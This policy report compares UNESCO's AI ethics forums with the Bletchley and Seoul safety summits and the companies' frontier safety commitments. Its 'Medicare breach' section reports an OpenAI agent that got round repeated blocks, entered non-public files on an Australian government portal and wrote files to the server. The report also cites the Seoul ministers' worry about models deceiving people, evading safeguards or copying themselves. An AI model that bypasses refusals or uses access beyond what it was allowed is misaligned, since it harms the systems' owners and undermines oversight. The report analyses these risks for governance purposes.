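UNESCO's main answer to that difficulty was the Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities, or GNAIS, which it launched on 26 June. The network grew out of a smaller project that UNESCO began in 2023 with the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure, whose representative told the Kranj forum that nobody knew how to control AI. The authority's *Designing Institutional Frameworks for the Ethical Governance of AI in the Netherlands* (2023) describes the plan for UNESCO to write case studies on supervising AI, compile good practice for particular problems, run training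 on it, and suggest how the various authorities might divide the work.

GNAIS offers something similar to the rest of the world. Its members are public bodies responsible for AI regulation, data protection, digital governance, cybersecurity or the oversight of innovation, according to *Strengthening AI Governance in Africa* (2026), the Shanghai university SUFE's copy of what appears to be a UNESCO article. They share experience, practices, tools and specialised training. Khodeli said the network would bring together countries that supervise AI in different ways.

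The network's co-chairs have very different roles. CNPD's *Announcement* (2026) reports that members elected the CNPD, Luxembourg's data protection commission, to co-chair the network with the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA). The CNPD is a privacy regulator in a small EU state, while SDAIA runs Saudi Arabia's national work on data and AI, so it promotes the technology as well as supervising it. The network has few African members. When UNESCO presented it to officials in Gabon in March 2026, a member of UNESCO's Libreville office said that Gabon would be the first French-speaking African country to join.

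GNAIS appears to have no power over the companies that develop models. The published descriptions mention no right to inspect a model, demand documents, delay a release or impose a fine, and a member can do these things only where its national law allows it. The descriptions also name no member from the United States or China, where most of the leading developers are.

The network can be useful even though it has no powers. A small regulator that writes to OpenAI alone has little leverage and may not know what to ask. If thirty regulators agreed on their questions and compared the answers, they could learn some of what UNESCO's assessment tools miss when a supplier declines to explain its model. The network would need staff who understand how developers test large models, and members who want it to do this work. So far, its public activity has consisted of meetings, elections and recruitment.

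The same day, UNESCO launched a parallel network for civil society organisations and universities. Early results from a survey by Globethics (2025), a founding member, suggested that such groups were kept out of AI governance by a lack of technical expertise, money, and knowledge of where they could take part. Fadi Daou, its director, called this "systemic disempowerment" and thought it a bigger obstacle than political resistance. Money had become scarcer that year, and Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, said in Bangkok that many groups had been struggling since President Trump shut down the American aid agency USAID.

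### Thirty-six papers

Researchers had a full day of their own on 24 June, when 36 papers chosen from an open call went before a workshop. Since anyone could submit, the papers give a rough idea of what people who wanted to come to a UNESCO forum were working on. IRCAI published summaries of the 12 that won prizes or honourable mentions, in IRCAI's *Global Forum on the Ethics of AI (GFEAI) 2025*. By main subject they divide as follows:

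| Main subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Education | 4 |
| National or regional AI policy | 4 |
| Technology for older people | 2 |
| Bias in recruitment | 1 |
| UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment | 1 |

Only one of the 12 winners, an education paper, is specifically about generative AI, and none is about catastrophic risk. The closest connection to safety is that an organisation called AI Safety Asia built one of the projects, an online guide to AI policy in Southeast Asia. Another winner, a phone app that reads tags on pill bottles, hardly concerns AI. It cut missed doses by 9.3% in a pilot.

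The twelve papers that judges liked may not be representative of the other 24, but IRCAI's description of the whole set fits the same pattern. It mentions governance frameworks, the environment, gender, culture, health and impact assessment. The call for papers also encouraged this focus by asking the social scientists and lawyers for work on themes from the Recommendation's policy areas. It offered little to researchers who study how models might help build biological weapons.

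The paper on generative AI shared first prize. Nancy Kwangwa, deputy librarian at the Women's University in Africa, in Zimbabwe, ran a programme there that taught students and academics how AI works, how to use it ethically, and how to avoid plagiarism and overdependence. She found that when students and staff learned about the risks and benefits together, they used the tools more responsibly and openly, and she recommended putting AI literacy into university curricula.

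The result is plausible, and a university can act on it next term. Its strength is unclear because IRCAI's summary doesn't include the number of participants, a comparison group or a measure of responsible use. People who have just taken a course on honest use of AI may also be more likely to report using it honestly. Still, the course is a practical example of capacity-building for generative AI, and few other items from Bangkok were as concrete.

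### The side events

According to Sellick's *From Dialogue to Action* (2025), two linked side events on 23 and 24 June produced a joint statement, which the BRIDGES Coalition and Chulalongkorn University published as *Seeding Ethical AI Stewardship for Shared Global Futures*. Most of it does not concern catastrophe, although one event's title referred to ethical AI "in a Time of Heightened Global Insecurity". Its 14 priorities include governing AI as a public good, respecting indigenous knowledge, giving communities a say over their data, and cutting AI's carbon emissions and water use. Under security, the participants listed cyberattacks, misinformation, conflict and migration caused by climate change.

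Two of the priorities involve hard technical problems. The participants wanted developers to build AI on deliberately chosen human values, though they acknowledged that some of these goals conflict, and they wanted AI systems to make their reasoning transparent to users. Researchers cannot yet do either reliably for large models, and the statement contains no proposal for how they might. The organisers promised to explore feeding their conclusions into UNESCO's revision of the RAM, which is a realistic way to gain some influence over countries' policies, though not over models.

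### Riyadh, September 2026

Saudi Arabia hosted the fourth forum, the first in an Arab country, from 14 to 17 September 2026, alongside its own Global AI Summit. The organisers planned more than 30 sessions and workshops with over 100 speakers for 1,200 participants. The forum was mainly meant to review how states had carried out the Recommendation, which was almost five years old, according to Ajel News' *UNESCO AI ethics forum to be held in Riyadh*.

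Models had become far more capable since the Bangkok forum. At the opening in Riyadh, UNESCO's deputy director-general, Åsa Regnér, said that "AI is advancing at unprecedented speed, while governance struggles to keep pace" (Xinhua, 2026, *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance*). She made familiar calls for more cooperation between countries, a fairer share in governance for all of them, and turning principles into practice. *UNESCO’s Ethics of AI forum opens in Riyadh* (Albasrawi, 2026) reports that she had told a press conference the day before that the forum aimed to strengthen national governance and make AI deliver for people and the planet.

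Abdullah Alghamdi, the president of SDAIA, connected the two more directly, saying that worries about the accelerating development of advanced AI called for building on UNESCO's principles with policies that states can enforce, effective risk-management tools, and institutions able to use them. Xinhua's Arabic report, *بدء أعمال منتدى اليونسكو العالمي لأخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي في الرياض* (2026), also lists his examples. Saudi Arabia had adopted a data protection law in 2021, a set of AI ethics principles in 2022, and a national framework for managing AI risk in 2026. It had also taught the basics of AI to more than a million people.

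Only the risk framework might address the worry Alghamdi began with, and the report does not say whether the framework covers advanced models. Training a million people in the basics is worthwhile, but it does not address that worry. Alghamdi also wanted countries to fit their policies to their own priorities and cultures, which suits education or media law better than it suits a model used worldwide.

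Thomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, was the most direct, saying that the forum was meeting amid growing concern about AI safety and oversight of AI's increasing capabilities. In the surviving accounts of the earlier forums, no opening speaker expressed this concern as plainly. He then discussed the energy and water that data centres use and the future of jobs.

The agenda changed much less than the speeches did. The newspaper Okaz listed the topics in advance as ethics and governance, responsible innovation, capacity-building and international policy, and the challenges of safety, privacy, bias and the digital divide. Safety was one item in a general list, though it had also appeared at Kranj. No available report mentions a session on frontier models, AI agents or catastrophic risk, but there may have been such a session, since neither a full programme nor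 a closing statement is available. Governments could also discuss these subjects elsewhere, including at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance two months earlier.

The call for papers is the best evidence of what the organisers thought had changed. The call, IRCAI's *Global Forum on the Ethics of AI (GFEAI) 2026* (2026), names the spread of generative AI and the rise of "agentic AI", meaning systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. The organisers thought these developments had shown the "urgency and prescience" of the Recommendation and raised new questions.

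Calling the Recommendation prescient is generous in the case of agents, because it barely covers systems that take hundreds of actions before anyone checks them. The organisers invited papers on how well the text fits "new technological realities", but the areas they listed were the environment, gender, culture, education, health and information. A paper on controlling agents would have had to go under another heading, perhaps the one on putting the Recommendation's principles into practice, since those principles include safety and human oversight.

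## How the Bletchley and Seoul summits differed from the forums

Governments held the safety summits mainly to address the control of powerful AI, which had no heading of its own in the Riyadh call for papers. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and the second jointly with South Korea in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Governments agreed one declaration at Bletchley and two main texts in Seoul, where sixteen companies also made promises about their own models. These texts and promises are all voluntary, like the UNESCO Recommendation.

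### What the governments agreed

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley text. Much of its opening would have suited a UNESCO forum. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories note that AI already affects housing, jobs, education and justice. They list human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and human oversight among the matters that need attention, and call all of them "critically important".

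The Bletchley Declaration warns that the most capable AI models, known as frontier AI, could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", on purpose or by accident. It says the dangers are hard to predict because nobody fully understands what these models can do. Its main concerns are cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. It gives developers of these models a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing.

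The declaration's closing agenda is narrower than its opening. The governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and to develop their own policies on them, which could differ by country. They also welcomed help for developing countries to build AI capacity. The declaration expressed concern about rights and bias but did not set out a similar programme of work on them.

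In Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, which names safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024) reproduces the declaration and its annex, a statement of intent on safety science. In the annex, the leaders say they want a network of public institutions that study AI safety. These institutions might exchange tests, share information about what models can do, and monitor incidents.

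Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement the next day. Brazil, China and Ireland, which had joined the Bletchley text, did not sign, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories. The statement is the most specific of the government texts. The ministers said a model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped people outside governments to make or use chemical or biological weapons. They said the same of a model able or inclined to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting round safeguards or copying itself without permission.

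The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers to define the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in Paris. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds.

### What the companies promised

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments cover the same ground from the developers' side. The UK government announced them on the first day in Seoul, and the policy archive AGORA keeps a copy, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The central procedure has four steps:

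1. The company assesses the risks of a frontier model throughout its life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explains how it chose them, and monitors how close the model is to crossing one.
3. It explains how it will keep the risk below those thresholds, for example by changing how the model behaves or by protecting an unreleased model from theft.
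4. It continues only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no safeguard is good enough, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

If tests showed that a new model could guide someone with little training through making a dangerous pathogen, the company would compare the result with its threshold, add safeguards, test again, and shelve the model if the safeguards kept failing. It also promised to assign staff and resources to this work, publish how it does this, and explain what part outsiders play.

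The fourth step sets a point at which development stops, which the signatories of the 2023 pause letter wanted and the Recommendation lacks. However, each company chooses that point and judges whether a model has reached it. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, shows that developers all set their biological thresholds at the point where a model gives "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help. Developers have to decide for themselves what these words mean.

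The companies had also agreed to explain how they arrived at their thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found that Anthropic had not done so, and quoted the company as being "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". Anthropic kept a list of worrying capabilities but shared it only with selected organisations, such as the AI Safety Institute. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed list could help people who want to cause harm, but the public then has to trust the company and the organisations that have seen the list.

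Each company was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai joined that month, according to MLex (2025). *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows that twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework by December 2025, including ten of the original sixteen. Of the other six, Mistral, Zhipu, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published nothing, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

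That is a poor record ten months after the deadline, and the commitments contain no penalty for missing it. Still, anyone can count how many companies have complied, which is not possible for the letter that eight companies signed with UNESCO at Kranj.

Microsoft is the only company that signed both the UNESCO letter and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, even counting the four companies added later. Three of the eight UNESCO signatories (Microsoft, LG AI Research and Salesforce) signed a broader text in Seoul, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024). Its fourteen original signatories promised to manage risks and respond to safety incidents, but also to train people, work with small firms and bring AI services to marginalised communities.

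### Where the two sets of meetings overlap

| | Safety summits | UNESCO forums |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley; 27 and the EU in the widest Seoul text; leading developers | People from 67 countries at Kranj and about 90 in Bangkok; officials, academics, NGOs and some companies |
| What they try to govern | The most capable general-purpose models, including unreleased ones | Any AI system, and the laws and institutions around it |
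| Harms they name most | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, evasion of human oversight | Discrimination, exclusion, disinformation, loss of privacy, harm to cultures and the environment |
| Who must act | Developers first, then governments | Governments first, including as buyers of AI |
| Instruments | Declarations; company commitments with thresholds | The Recommendation; the RAM and EIA; the eight-company letter |
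| Lasting institutions | AI safety institutes and a planned network between them; an international scientific report | An observatory, a pool of experts, and networks of supervisors and civil society groups |

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, which tests models, around the time of the Bletchley summit. In a statement to Parliament, the UK government also credited the summit with the scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A ministry that wanted to know what a new model could do would need the institute and the report rather than UNESCO's institutions.

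The texts overlap more than the programmes did. In Seoul, the leaders called for linguistic and gender diversity and for narrower digital divides, and the ministers promised capacity-building with developing countries. UNESCO could have endorsed all of it. But the ministers set out no procedure for inclusivity comparable to the thresholds they planned for weapons. Inclusivity had roughly the same place in Seoul as safety has in the Recommendation, in that everyone endorsed it but the detailed work was on other subjects.

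Some of the same governments attended both the summits and the forums. Chile, which UNESCO treats as a model, and Saudi Arabia, which hosted the Riyadh forum, both signed the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The other three forum hosts, the Czech Republic, Slovenia and Thailand, signed none of the three summit texts in their own names, although the EU signed all of them.

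### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website without permission. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), OpenAI's researchers had asked an internal model to look into public spending on medicine. After being blocked repeatedly, the agent found a way round the blocks and reached non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It also wrote files to the server.

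The damage was small. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent had reached aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said the incident happened "during internal training and evaluation". The model had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

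What happened afterwards was slower than the breach itself. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents that a minister tabled in parliament:

| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent fails to get non-public data from a health institute, then breaches the Medicare portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" |
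| 10 September | OpenAI emails a mailbox that takes security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia, the agency in charge, notices the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |

It took nine days from the email for the news to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute.

Applying the two approaches to this case is this report's own analysis. An Ethical Impact Assessment (EIA), UNESCO's check on a single system, would probably never have taken place, because Services Australia was running a website, not buying AI.

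OpenAI could have done an EIA itself. Its staff would have recorded a harmless aim, research on health spending, and probably would not have listed an Australian agency among those affected. The useful part would have been the question about when someone should stop the system immediately. "When it tries to get round a refusal" is a good answer if someone is watching. But an EIA examines one system in an expected use, and OpenAI was running so many agents that it found this incident only by searching billions of runs afterwards.

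A Seoul-style threshold is better suited to this case because the company commitments cover models before release. Assessors would have tested how well the model could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, and a high enough result would have called for stronger safeguards or for stopping the work. Breaking into one badly protected statistics portal does not establish whether this model should have reached such a threshold.

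The threshold could also have missed the problem. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies capability thresholds as a shared feature of the companies' frameworks, and these thresholds concern severe harm. An agent can ignore a refusal while staying well below them. The Seoul ministers partly anticipated this. They included a model's "propensity" to evade oversight as well as its ability to do so, and a company that measures only ability would not detect that propensity.

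Neither approach deals properly with the late warning. Under the Seoul commitments, companies share sensitive details with trusted bodies such as their home governments, which for OpenAI is the US government. They have no specific duty to tell a foreign agency that their model has broken into the agency's server. OpenAI had also signed the Seoul business pledge, which promises a response to safety incidents but sets no deadline and does not say whom to tell.

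UNESCO's country review, the RAM, is better suited to Canberra's part in the delay than a threshold or an EIA, because it examines institutions. A good reviewer might have asked who handles a report that a foreign AI has got into a government system, which is much the same question Albanese's taskforce is now asking. Requiring developers to report such incidents within days, and naming an office in each country to receive the reports, would probably have helped more than any of the existing tools.

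### Does catastrophic risk crowd out present harm?

*Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-developed case against the summits' priorities. David Leslie, one of its twelve authors, helped present UNESCO's Observatory at Kranj. The paper argues that researchers have already documented a great deal of harm from these models, and that governments draw attention away from it by concentrating on technical safety and "speculative" catastrophe. It names Bletchley as a prominent example. It adds that the communities AI harms most have little say in how it is governed.

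They reviewed 167 papers to show what the summits were neglecting, and sorted the risks and harms to individuals, society and the natural world into 14 categories. Bias and discrimination came up especially often. The review is good evidence that concern about these harms is broad, but it does not test the most important claim against the summits, that worry about catastrophe reduces the attention other harms receive. None of the papers is later than October 2023, so they also contain little about AI agents of the kind that entered the Medicare portal.

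Supporters of the summits' approach reply that, as the Bletchley Declaration points out, nobody can reliably predict what the next model will do. If one possible result is an engineered epidemic, waiting for a well-documented case means waiting too long. Few companies build such models, so a small meeting can include most of the people able to test or stop them. A forum for more than 190 states would take much longer to agree on a threshold, and most of those states would have no developer to apply it to. But the same argument could justify work on almost any imaginable danger, so its supporters need some evidence that the danger they describe is becoming real.

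The Medicare breach is modest evidence of this kind. Nobody died or lost private data, so it does not show that a catastrophe is near. But a system bypassing its limits without anyone telling it to was largely a hypothetical worry for ministers at Bletchley in 2023. By 2026 a prime minister was explaining a real case to reporters, so "speculative" is no longer a good description of the whole category.

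Recent evidence also supports the critics. A March 2026 study of company practice by UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation found that firms were sidelining human rights and environmental effects in their AI governance. Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* states that 31% of companies claimed to have AI training programmes but only 12% offered structured, comprehensive training. These findings are stronger evidence for the claim of neglect than for the claim of crowding out. Most of those companies had made no public commitment on AI governance of any kind, so plans for stopping bioweapons are very unlikely to have distracted them.

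The critics have a stronger case about who takes part. Bletchley had three African governments and two Latin American ones. Leaving most countries out is hard to justify when an agent with internet access can reach a server anywhere and cause harm outside the developers' home countries. Australia had signed every government text at both summits and had its own safety institute, yet it learned of the breach through a public mailbox. A country outside the process could hardly expect better notice. The specialised testing can stay with a few developers and institutes, but that is a poor reason to limit who sets the rules on reporting and redress.

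### Paris, Delhi and the United Nations

The summits took up UNESCO's subjects faster than the forums took up the summits' subjects. France and India chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and its closing statement was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI. China signed the statement, but the United States and Britain did not. It did not include the severe-risk thresholds that the Seoul ministers had hoped to prepare by then. The themes of India's AI Impact Summit in Delhi a year later were people, planet and progress, and much of its programme would have suited the Bangkok forum.

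The broader agenda gave governments of countries without a frontier AI developer more reason to attend. It also left less room for the issue that had brought governments to Bletchley, the risks of frontier AI, at a time when models were becoming better at acting on their own.

The UN Global Dialogue on AI governance, held in July 2026 and open to all UN members, came closer to joining the two agendas. Secretary-General António Guterres used it to call for common baselines for frontier systems, though he cannot impose them. Such baselines would address the weakest part of the Seoul commitments, which is that each company sets its own limits, and would give countries without a developer some say in what the limits are.

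AAP's *'Wait and see'* reports that in September Donald Trump rejected calls for countries to rein in AI together. Albanese said he would keep pressing for guardrails. Eleven of the twenty companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments are American, so a baseline without the US government would depend on those companies accepting it voluntarily or on other governments making it a condition of selling to their citizens.
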